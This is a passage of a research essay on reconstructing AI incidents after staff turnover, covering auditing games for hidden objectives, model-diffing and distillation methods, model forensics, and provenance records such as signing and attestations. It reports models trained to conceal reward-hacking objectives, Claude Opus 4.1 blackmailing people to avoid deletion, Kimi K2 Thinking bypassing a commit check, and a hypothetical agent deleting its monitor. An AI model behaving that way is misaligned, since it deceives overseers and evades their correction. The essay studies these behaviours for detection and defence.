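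Zeki's ratio of hires to departures is a poor measure of lost knowledge because it depends heavily on hiring. If two companies each lose 50 people, the one that hires 1,100 scores 22 and the one that hires 100 scores 2.

According to SignalFire, 33% of OpenAI's recruits left within two years. If they kept leaving at that rate, about 67% would be gone after five and a half years, which is how long it took to recover the crash data in the Key Largo case. If three of them had designed a reward and their departures were independent, the chance that all three had left would be about 4% after two years and 30% after five and a half. The real chance is probably higher, because colleagues often leave together.

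The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reports that SpaceX's AI group laid off around 60 people within a week, including most of the team behind Grok Imagine, its tool for making images and video. According to TensorFeed, a news aggregator, none of xAI's 11 founders other than Musk remained by April 2026. That would include Igor Babuschkin, who had publicly explained the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt in February 2025.

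### Departures from safety roles

Nobody seems to have counted departures from safety roles, so the evidence is anecdotal. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within a week of each other in February. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct.

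Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, rather than in a safety role. According to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026), he had spent three years on it, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He may therefore remember why the two companies made particular choices about their training data.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left in the autumn of 2026 and told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". Rapid hiring probably explains much of this, but if he is right, few of OpenAI's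 current staff were there when it released GPT-4 in March 2023.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is what people have learned by doing their work but have not written down. *Please do not go* (2024), a study of turnover among software engineers, warns that large projects risk losing it when developers leave. Some tacit knowledge is skill, such as sensing early that a training run is going wrong. Much of it is the reasons for decisions, which somebody could have recorded in a sentence.

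Suppose a training log shows that a run stopped at step 40,000 and restarted from a checkpoint saved at step 36,000. The log may contain only the step numbers, not the reason for the restart. If a machine failed, the restart probably doesn't matter, but if an engineer went back because the model's answers had turned hostile, the data between those two steps is an important lead.

A list of training data can be just as unhelpful. It might include a web forum for one model and omit it for the next without giving the reason. The team may have dropped the forum because its owner complained, because it duplicated another source, or because it taught the model to insult people. Only the last reason would make it urgent for an investigator to find out whether copies of the forum's posts were still in the data.

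### Evidence from software teams

No study appears to have measured how much harder an AI incident is to explain after the people who built the model have left. The closest evidence is about ordinary software.

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) examined 1,932 popular GitHub projects in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*. They estimated each project's truck factor, which is the number of people who would have to leave before the project was in serious trouble. Their algorithm identifies each file's main authors from who created and changed it, then looks for the smallest group of people who are main authors of at least half the files. That group was one person in 57% of the projects and two people in another 25%.

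All the core developers had left 315 of the projects. Only 128 of these (41%) gained a new core developer, and most gained just one. The code was public throughout, so access to the files was not enough to keep the other 187 going. But some of those may have been finished, or nobody may have cared enough to take them over.

Avelino and colleagues also surveyed 33 of the developers who had taken over. The barriers these developers mentioned most were lack of time and of access to the main copy of the code. Only three mentioned lack of experience. This suggests that a capable newcomer can learn somebody else's code, though the survey did not cover people who tried and gave up. And in just over half of the rescued projects, all the new core developers had contributed before the old ones left, so they may have learned directly from their predecessors.

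*Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects, many of them much smaller. About 90% had lost their core developers at least once, and 27% of those recovered. The definitions probably explain part of the difference. Avelino and colleagues counted a developer as gone only if the project was still receiving contributions a year later. Nourry and colleagues seem to have counted anyone who was inactive for a year, which would include developers whose projects were finished.

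Studies of turnover and code quality disagree. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) describes a 2015 study which found that modules had more bugs when more newcomers from outside the project worked on them, but that moves within a project did no harm. *Free Open Source Communities Sustainability* (2024) found no statistical evidence that turnover affected defect density in projects in the Apache Software Foundation's incubator. *Incubation and Beyond* (2025), also about Apache projects, suggests that established development practices reduce the effect of turnover. Bug counts are a poor measure of whether the remaining staff could explain an old fault.

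Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025) came closer to that question in *Learning From Software Failures*, for which they interviewed ten engineers at a national space research centre and five from other organisations. At the space centre, everyone relied on the same senior colleague when they had a problem. Half of them said nobody documented the lessons from failures, and all had seen the same kinds of failure more than once. One said that people would recall an earlier fix "only if the person who fixed it...is still there". The senior engineer described a call from a project manager who was in tears because a satellite would not start. The engineer recognised the failure at once, because a fix for it had existed for three months.

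This is a small study of one department, and two of the ten interviewees helped write it. But the centre writes flight software, where mistakes can have serious consequences, so it had more reason than most organisations to keep good notes.

### Fogbank

The American nuclear weapons programme once had to relearn how to make a classified material code-named Fogbank, which is used in some warheads, including the submarine-launched W76. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began planning to refurbish the W76 and needed new Fogbank.

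GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had few records of how Fogbank, a warhead material, was made in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant survived. NNSA planned to build a new plant and spend two years perfecting the process there, but the plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with the final batches, and an emergency effort failed to fix them in time. NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late.

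NNSA spent an extra $69 million: $22 million on the production problems, $23 million on developing a substitute, and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant ready while it waited. GAO mostly blamed poor management, not the loss of staff, and noted that the delay to the new plant almost exactly matched the delay to the warhead. NNSA's own review of an earlier warhead had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again", so the agency should have expected trouble.

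According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which summarises a 2009 article in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, staff reconstructed the process from historical records and produced Fogbank that was purer than the original, but the warheads needed one of the impurities. Historic Mysteries, a popular history site, attributes the difference to modern cleaning methods, which removed the substance that the impurity came from. It also implies that the original makers did not know the impurity mattered.

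If so, complete records from the 1980s would have misled the new team too, because they would have listed the ingredients and steps the makers thought important and left out an impurity they believed was irrelevant. Interviews with retired workers would have had the same gap, but a worker might have mentioned how they used to clean the ingredients, and a chemist who heard this could have spotted the difference.

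In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe for Fogbank but conceded that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work. This is compatible with GAO's account, since an organisation can have a recipe and still be unable to make it work.

Anthropic's engineers made a similar mistake in August 2025, when they removed a workaround for Claude's token ranking without knowing everything it did. This is a good reason to keep checkpoints and training data as well as descriptions of them, because the originals may contain something important that nobody noticed at the time.

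NukeWatch, a group that favours eventual disarmament, is more hopeful in *Curating the Stockpile*, arguing that NNSA recovered the knowledge once it made this a priority. That is true, although it took most of a decade. NNSA also knew what the finished material had to do and could test each batch, whereas someone investigating a deleted model has nothing to test an explanation against.

### Former staff as witnesses

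An investigator can try to find the people who left, but their contracts may limit what they can say. A confidentiality clause forbids them to share the company's private information, and a non-disparagement clause forbids them to criticise the company. A useful answer could breach both. For example, a former engineer who says that the company gave user ratings too much weight in training is sharing a confidential detail and criticising the company.

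Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped these terms after the press reported them. Robinson has since been able to write in *The Atlantic* that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He could criticise the culture without revealing any secrets, but explaining why one of his 12 reports left something out might be much harder.

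Many former employees now work for competitors. By Zeki's count, 60% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Neither their old employer nor their new one is likely to want them discussing how DeepMind trains its models.

Other former employees are in dispute with the company. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) covers a lawsuit by a former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank. Such a witness may know a great deal, but an investigator would have to allow for their interest in the outcome. Witnesses can also be wrong, as the Tesla technician in the Key Largo case seems to have been.

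Whistleblower laws override some of these contracts. California's SB 53 protects employees who manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or government official to report a suspected breach of the law. The EU's whistleblower rules cover breaches of the AI Act and also protect people who have already left.

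These laws are for people who have wrongdoing or danger to report. An engineer who remembers why the team dropped a web forum from the training data has neither, and may not realise the information matters. A court can compel that engineer to testify, but an outside group like METR cannot. Anthropic's agreement with METR frees employees to speak, but does not clearly cover former employees.

A company can deal with much of this in advance through a cooperation clause, in which a departing employee agrees to answer questions about their work later, usually with expenses paid. To be useful in an independent inquiry, the clause should also release them from confidentiality when they speak to an investigator the company has approved. Without that release, the clause helps only the company, which might prefer not to ask questions. The company also has to record who worked on what so that people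 know whom to call.

### Whether AI can replace their memory

AI may make companies less dependent on individual employees. When an AI agent writes code, the company can store the agent's instructions and written reasoning with the code. Few human programmers provide such a record. AI can also search records that no person has time to read, as METR's team found at OpenAI. It can spot faults that human reviewers miss, as Opus 4.7 did in Claude Code.

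The space centre is a useful test of this argument because its engineers already had searchable records, including a wiki of lessons learned that most of them barely knew existed. One engineer had checked old issues and meeting notes only two or three times. The information was scattered across several systems, and nobody had time to look. AI search could solve both of these problems, but it could not help the half who said that nobody wrote the lessons down.

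AI-written code has the same weakness. If an engineer tells an agent to remove a data source without giving a reason, the transcript shows who asked and when, but the reason is lost when the engineer leaves. An investigator cannot recover it by questioning the agent later. Without the old transcript, the model can only infer a reason from the code, and it may present that guess as confidently as if it remembered the request.

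There may also be less human knowledge to lose. Someone who writes a program by hand has to understand most of it, at least for a while, but someone who approves an agent's work may never understand it. In that case the truck factor is zero from the first day, and keeping every employee would not help. An article in MSDN (2016), a Microsoft magazine for programmers, used Fogbank to argue that even a major investment in documentation cannot record everything. Stored transcripts make the documentation far more complete, but they leave out whatever neither the engineer nor the agent noticed.

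A company could test how much it depends on its staff by giving people who were not involved the records of an old fault whose cause it already knows. They would be allowed to use any AI tools but not to speak to the original team. If they failed to find the cause, the company could let them question the team and record every answer that was missing from the files.

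## Experiments in diagnosing a model one did not build

Researchers already test whether investigators can diagnose a model they did not build. They usually train a fault into the model, keep the details secret, and ask people or AI agents who had no part in the training to find it. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can count the successes and see which kinds of access help.

### The 2025 auditing game

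In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published in March 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of pleasing a reward model, the program that scores answers during reinforcement learning. Reward models have biases, so they may give high scores for features that don't improve an answer. OpenAI's reward for the Nerdy style, for example, favoured mentions of goblins. Marks and colleagues taught their model about known biases, partly through documents describing them, and trained it both to exploit those biases and not to reveal what it was doing.

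Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three could study its weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and did not find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the teams also used behavioural tests and interpretability tools, but that success "relied heavily on access to samples of the training data".

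The training data was probably so useful because it plainly described the biases. A team that found these descriptions could see what the model's odd habits had in common. Someone who only talks to the model may notice the same habits, but they look like separate quirks, and the model has learned not to reveal the link between them.

The game cannot show how much the weights mattered, because the fourth team had neither weights nor data. With only one team in that position, bad luck or less skill may also have played a part. But *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a second game, in which auditors had to spot models that deliberately did badly on tests, and prompting the models was not enough on its own.

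### Success rates with different tools

A human team can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In July 2025, Bricken and colleagues replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start fresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues then built 56 models for such agents to investigate. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Each was then trained in one of two ways not to admit it.

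The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each target model, then submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each target with each set of tools.

| What the investigator could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
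| Chat, and having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and choosing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, and altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best methods take the model out of its usual role. A model that has learned to hide something when it answers a user may still reveal it when it continues a document or writes the user's part. One target model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When the investigator made it write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

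These three methods used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. Without the second model, they did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator underused them. It never tried raw text in two thirds of the runs where it could have.

Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity need the weights. They helped only with the easiest targets, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against admissions, they made the investigator slightly worse. An investigator may still need the weights, because the best methods require control over the exact text that goes into the model. Anyone who can run the weights has that control, but a chat window does not offer it and a public API may not.

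How the target learned its behaviour mattered as much as the tools. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had weaker training against admitting it, but in only 22.2% of runs on models that had learned it from conversations and had stronger training. Someone investigating a real incident will rarely know in advance how hard their case is.

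More capable investigators would probably do better, since some of the failures came from misinterpreting evidence. One target became more and more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

A larger limitation is that AuditBench tests whether an investigator can identify a model's behaviour. After an incident, people usually already know what the model did and want to know why. The success rates above do not measure how often investigators could explain a behaviour.

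### What an earlier checkpoint adds

An investigator with an earlier version of the model can look for what changed. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes two ways to do this for a fine-tuned model. The first needs the weights of both versions and isolates the main direction in which fine-tuning moved them. The second needs only each version's probabilities for the next token, and exaggerates the differences so they show up in the text.

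Investigators can also train an earlier checkpoint to expose hidden behaviour in a later one. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, used 14 of the AuditBench models as teachers. They trained a student on each teacher's answers to ordinary requests, such as general chat questions. The student was the model the teacher had been made from, before anyone planted the behaviour.

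When asked directly about hidden goals, the teacher models disclosed their planted behaviour in about 22% of answers. The student models did so in about 65%, measured at the point in training when each student disclosed it most often. An AI auditor that did not know the behaviour identified at least its topic from three answers in 78% of attempts with students and 38% with teachers. The students had apparently learned the behaviour more readily than the tendency to hide it, even when Prasanna and colleagues removed every training example that openly showed the behaviour.

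The students' admissions could have been false, so Prasanna and colleagues also trained a student on answers from a model with no planted behaviour. Its rate of false admissions was at most 1.5% for 12 of the 14 behaviours, but 16.5% for the other two, which involved self-promotion and making users emotionally attached. An investigator would need to run the same comparison before relying on a student's admissions.

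The effect largely disappeared when the student came from a different base model. A company that keeps only the final weights therefore could not use this method, and Prasanna and colleagues recommend using a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. The method might help with a deleted model, because in one variant they trained students only on the text of the answers, which a company may still have in its logs. These students admitted less, however, and nobody seems to have tried the method on a model that no longer exists.

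### Mistake or misalignment

Once investigators know what a model did, they still have to explain why. The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this work model forensics. It classes a bad action as a mistake if the model caused harm without realising it, and as misalignment if the model knowingly violated the user's intent.

Suppose a coding agent deletes the program that monitors it. It may have been trying to make the system faster, in which case the company can simply block destructive commands until a person approves them. If the agent deleted the program to escape monitoring, it will probably look for a way around the block, so the company needs stronger and more expensive safeguards.

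The post lists ten worrying behaviours for which researchers later found a more innocent explanation. In one, testers planted defamatory articles about Anthropic in Claude Opus 4.5's search results, and the model made up other results instead. This looked like an attempt to protect the company, but researchers found that the model had taken the articles for a prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack it), which it had been trained to ignore.

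Investigators can also attribute too much of a model's bad behavior to its prompt. In another of the ten cases, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who were about to delete it. Removing an instruction that told the model to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. The instruction clearly encouraged blackmail, but 18% is still a high rate without it. An investigator who keeps editing a prompt will often find a version in which the model behaves well, and this proves little unless the edit tests a particular explanation.

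Some cases fit neither definition neatly. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed it had permission to attack.

*Model Incrimination*, the paper the post is based on, describes a two-step method and tries it in six test environments. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought for possible explanations. They then change the prompt or the environment in ways that should affect the behaviour if a given explanation is right. Since nobody knows the true motive, the paper relies on agreement between independent experiments.

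The second step is necessary because a model's stated reasons can mislead. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, to improve an email to investors. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model warned the investors in 65% of runs. When Aditya and Gerson removed the ethical concerns from the file, the rate fell to 35%, a drop about three times larger than any other single change produced. Yet ethics was not the reason the model cited most often.

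Ethics did not fully explain the disclosures either. The model disclosed the problem in 88% of runs when the recipient was the company's board, 23% when it was a regulator and 11% when it was landlords. If ethics alone had driven the disclosures, the model should have told the regulator more often. Aditya and Gerson concluded that it mattered whether the recipient had money at stake, which nobody would have learned from a single transcript.

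### Kimi K2 Thinking's shortcut

The forensics post describes a case involving Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model. The researchers gave the model a small programming job on an existing software library. It had to add a type checker, which looks for places where code uses the wrong kind of data, and set the checker to run before every commit (a saved change to the code). The model also had to add and commit a marker file.

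The library already contained many type errors, so the new checker blocked the model's own commit. The model could fix all the errors first, as its instructions required, or find a way around the check. It chose a workaround in 13% of runs.

In its chain of thought, the model often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and sometimes argued that its own approach was more proper than the user's. This suggested laziness, a tendency to choose whatever takes less effort, which the researchers took as their first hypothesis. The main alternative was that the model had misunderstood the job and thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone. They also considered whether the model knew the user would disapprove. The researchers could test a prediction from each of these possibilities.

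| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model avoids effort | With fewer errors to fix, it takes the workaround less often | The rate fell smoothly as the number of errors fell |
| The model thinks it should leave the errors alone | Asked what somebody else should do in this situation, it sometimes recommends leaving them | It never did |
| The model knows the user would disapprove | After a workaround, it tries to avoid scrutiny | It never did |

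To test the third prediction, the researchers let Kimi choose between a broad review of its work, which would catch the workaround, and a narrow one, which would miss it. If Kimi had been trying to hide its cheating, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after cheating than after honest work, but it did not.

The first two results support each other, because misread instructions would not obviously explain why the model followed them more often when there was less to do. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real.

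They found no substantial evidence of misalignment, but they were much less sure of this finding. The model may have suspected a test, or not understood what the choice of review meant. It may also have known that the user would disapprove and been unwilling to hide what it had done. That last possibility is a serious weakness in the test, because plenty of people knowingly break rules without hiding it. The model also claimed that its approach was more proper than the user's, which suggests it had noticed a difference between the two. They also say that such problems limit their confidence in the finding.

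Even the firmer conclusion took many runs. If a change halved the workaround rate from 13% to 6.5%, an investigator would need roughly 320 runs with the change and 320 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### What has to survive for this method to work

According to the post, a company must save at least the full message history and snapshots of the file system for each incident. Investigators also need a model they can run and reasoning they can read.

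The Kimi case shows why the message history is not enough. Suppose the company had saved the conversation but not the files, and somebody fixed the library's type errors a month after the incident. If an investigator then restored the conversation and gave the model the current library, nothing would block the commit. The model would finish the job properly every time, and the investigator might conclude that the first run was a fluke.

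Readable reasoning matters because it gives investigators hypotheses to test. The post describes a hypothetical chain of thought that nobody can follow directly but that can be used to answer any yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour reliably. This might be enough for a monitor checking a fixed list of dangers, but not for an investigator, who has to know what to ask. Few people would have thought to ask whether Opus 4.5 had mistaken an article about Anthropic for an attack. If models write down less of their reasoning, as Lindsey reports of Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators will need another source of hypotheses.

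An exact replay is usually impossible if the model used live outside services. A website or database may respond differently today, sometimes because the model changed it the first time. Repeating a request can also repeat the harm. If the retailer in the refund example reconnected its old agent to the live payment system, the agent would find the March refunds already on the customers' accounts and might pay some of them again.

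The post suggests having a language model simulate the missing replies, as Anthropic did in some of its reruns. This is safer, but the simulation may leave out the detail that set off the behaviour, or contain something that makes the model suspect a test. A company can reduce the problem by recording every reply when it first arrives. Those recordings are enough until the model does something it didn't do the first time, after which the investigator has to simulate the replies.

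### Repairing a fault without understanding it

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online shop, without relying on outside services. AI agents in the simulation issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. The software can restore the shop to any earlier moment by repeating the agent's recorded actions and checking that every result matches the original exactly.

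They then gave 13 AI models the complete records of 62 failed runs. For each run, a model had to pick one step and replace the agent's action there with a better one. The software restored the shop to that moment, made the change, and let the original agent carry on five times. It did the same with the agent's original action, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without help. The score was the difference between the two success rates, so if the agent succeeded in four of five runs with the change and one of five without it, the score would be 60 percentage points.

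Grok 4.7 had the best average, 51.3 points, though the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. In five of the 62 runs, no model could repair the failure. So a newcomer with perfect records and a fully restorable system can often find a change that would have prevented the failure. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that this change may not be at the point where things first went wrong.

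*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between repair and diagnosis by giving AI models simulated gene networks, each with one hidden fault. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each restored all 20 networks of medium difficulty to health, but Opus correctly identified the fault in only 55% of them and Sonnet in 35%. A model could make up for the fault with a change further along the network without finding its cause.

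Missing evidence rarely explained the wrong diagnoses, since the available experiments could have identified the fault in 53 of the 60 networks in the whole study. The models diagnosed the fault correctly 71% of the time when they had pushed the true cause both up and down, and 4% of the time when they had pushed it in only one direction. Models may have tested the true cause more thoroughly when they had already identified it as likely, so testing in both directions may not explain the whole difference.

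An investigator could apply the same idea to a language model, although gene networks are different systems. In the refund example, someone who suspected the instruction to keep customers happy could try both strengthening it and deleting it. If refunds rose with the stronger version and fell without the instruction, there would be much better evidence that the instruction caused them.

### Planted causes and intact records

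A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model on a narrow topic leaves marks that researchers can see by comparing the trained model's internal activity with the original's. A habit a model picks up gradually from millions of varied examples may leave no such marks. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that narrow training could make their models unusually easy to audit. The investigators in their study also knew there was something to find.

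In another respect, planted faults may be harder to find than real ones, because Marks et al. and Sheshadri et al. trained their models to hide the fault, whereas nobody trained ChatGPT to hide its interest in goblins. The experiments therefore do not show whether real investigations would succeed more or less often.

Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, investigated a fault that nobody had planted in OLMo 2, a family of open models. The models had become more willing to give harmful answers during a stage of training that taught them to prefer some answers to others. Goodfire ranked the training examples by how likely they were to have caused the change. It then removed the top 30,000, or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, and repeated that stage from the checkpoint before it. Retraining tests a cause much more directly than prompting the finished model.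 Goodfire could do this because it had the training data and OLMo 2's developers had released the intermediate checkpoints.

None of these experiments tested the effect of time. The auditors worked on models that still ran, and no system prompts or transcripts had been lost. Researchers could test this by giving auditors the same faulty model with a different kind of evidence missing each time. The AuditBench models would be convenient to start with because Sheshadri and colleagues have released them with their training data.

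## Tools and frameworks for keeping a model's history

The researchers who ran those experiments knew which models they had given the auditors and how they had trained each one. Someone investigating a real incident years later may find several similar files on an old disk, with no sign of which one customers used or what went into it. A model's provenance is its documented history, covering its data, code, earlier versions and later changes. Software companies already have tools for recording the provenance of ordinary programs and have adapted several of them to AI models.

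### One model, a fine-tune and an update

Suppose the retailer in the refund example had built its agent on an open-weight model and run it on its own servers. It downloaded the model in January and fine-tuned it on past customer conversations in February. On 3 March it updated the agent by training the model further on satisfaction ratings, and the excessive refunds began. The team has since left, and in December an investigator finds three sets of weights and needs to know which one the agent was using when it issued those refunds.

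A cryptographic hash can identify which weights a server was running. It is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 64 characters however large the file is, and changing a single weight gives a completely different string. If the server's log for 10 March includes the hash of the weights it had loaded, an investigator who has three saved sets of weights can hash each one and see which matches. The hash doesn't show who made the file, and it can't be used to recover a deleted file.

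A digital signature shows who vouched for a file. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that the software hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The manifest can include the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If it includes the tokenizer, the check would fail if somebody later replaced the tokenizer, even if the weights were unchanged.

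One signing option ties the signature to a named account, so the investigator may also learn whom to look for. The original developer's signature stops matching once the retailer changes the weights, so the retailer has to sign the February and March versions itself. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends signing as soon as possible after training and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between.

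An attestation is a signed statement about a model, such as how it was made or how it scored on a test. The attestation for the March update could list the February weights, the ratings file and the training code, each with its hash. The investigator would then know that the ratings went into the March version but not the February one, and could give both versions the same late claims to see whether the ratings made a difference.

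An attestation can still be false. CoSAI leaves readers to decide whose statements to trust, and to stop trusting anyone they catch making a false one. Its claim that signing makes developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures" is too strong, because the retailer could sign every file correctly and still have trained its agent carelessly.

A bill of materials lists what went into a model, including its datasets, code, parent models and licences. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, were first used for ordinary software. If the developer of the open-weight model announced in November that some of its training data was poisoned, the retailer could search its bills of materials for everything it had built on that model. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that these formats describe a model's ancestry but provide no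 cryptographic way to verify it. A company can partly fix this by signing the list.

| Record | What it shows about the March version | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The server loaded these exact weights on 10 March | Who made them, and how |
| Signature | The holder of the key vouched for these files, and nobody has changed them since | Whether the signer had checked how the model behaved |
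| Attestation | According to the signer, the team trained the February version further on the ratings | Whether the statement is true and complete |
| Bill of materials | Which parent model, data and code the team listed | Whether the list is right, and why the team chose them |

The retailer also has to keep the old records when it updates the agent again. If the April manifest replaced the March one, the investigator could verify the April model and still be testing the wrong version.

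All four records describe files, so none of them proves which model produced a particular answer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing record "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated link between a model's behaviour and the exact version, settings, retrieved documents and serving software that produced it. According to Sharif, no system in commercial use signs each output in a way that ties it to a model version. Until one does, investigators depend on the server's log being accurate.

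### Compressed copies

People who run open models often use a compressed (quantised) copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits, for example about four instead of 16, so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. Usually a third party makes the copy, and the developer's signature doesn't cover it. The third party can sign the copy, but its signature doesn't prove that the copy came from the original model without other changes. To prove that, somebody has to repeat the compression and get a file with the same hash.

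Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked whether the compression could be repeated for the 200 most downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no suitable file. The original weights and other inputs were available for up to 148 of the other 198, but none of the 198 recorded the software environment needed to repeat the compression, such as the compiler and its settings, partly because the file format has no standard field for it. Ordinary software shows that the problem can be solved. After a decade of work, developers can rebuild more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, and get identical files.

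Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four collections whose publisher disclosed more than most. They could match one file using only the published instructions. They worked out that the instructions left out two details: which parts of the model the publisher had stored more precisely, and a compiler setting that affects rounding. With both details, they matched seven files on one common type of processor and five on another. The publisher had made the remaining file with an older release of the compression software, and none of the six setups they tried could reproduce it.

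The publisher had also used a file of statistics showing which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai recalculated one of these files from the same model and the same text, and none of its 186 sets of values exactly matched the original. Compressing the model with the new statistics changed 141 of its 335 blocks of weights. A company that keeps only the instructions for each step may be unable to reproduce the result, so it should also keep each step's output.

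These differences may hardly affect behaviour. In one test, changing the rounding setting moved a model's score for predicting text from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But this was one kind of test on one model, so an investigator studying a rare behaviour could not assume that the two copies were equivalent. The retailer can avoid the problem by archiving the compressed file it ran, which is smaller than the original.

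### How many models have these records

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and NGC was the first major model hub to do so. Signing models is the first of CoSAI's three levels of maturity. At the second, each signature links to those of the model's parents and other dependencies, and at the third, the company adds detailed attestations and checks them automatically.

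No one seems to have counted signed models across the industry. Signing is far from universal even in ordinary software, where the tools are much older. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion code commits, and warns that the people who sign tend to be prominent or unusually careful about security.

Missing training data records have been measured better. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) studied 152,246 models, made up of the Hugging Face models with at least one "like" and the models they were built on. They could link 39,942 of these (26%) to a training dataset, even counting datasets named only for a parent model. About 19% of the 12,514 dataset names they collected did not lead to a dataset they could identify. An earlier analysis of 159,000 models, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found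 that training data was disclosed for only 14%. The two samples differ too much to show whether disclosure has improved.

Records also get lost when people reuse a model. Jewitt and colleagues studied licence notices, which people are supposed to copy when they redistribute a work. When a dataset had a complete notice, 27.59% of the models trained on it kept the notice, and when a model had a complete notice, only 5.75% of the applications using it kept the notice. Records that take more effort to pass on than a text file, such as the settings of a training run, probably survive less often.

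These figures mostly describe public models from volunteers and small teams. OpenAI's search of its old training runs suggests that closed developers may keep better records, but outsiders can't measure how complete those records are.

### OLMo, a model with a public history

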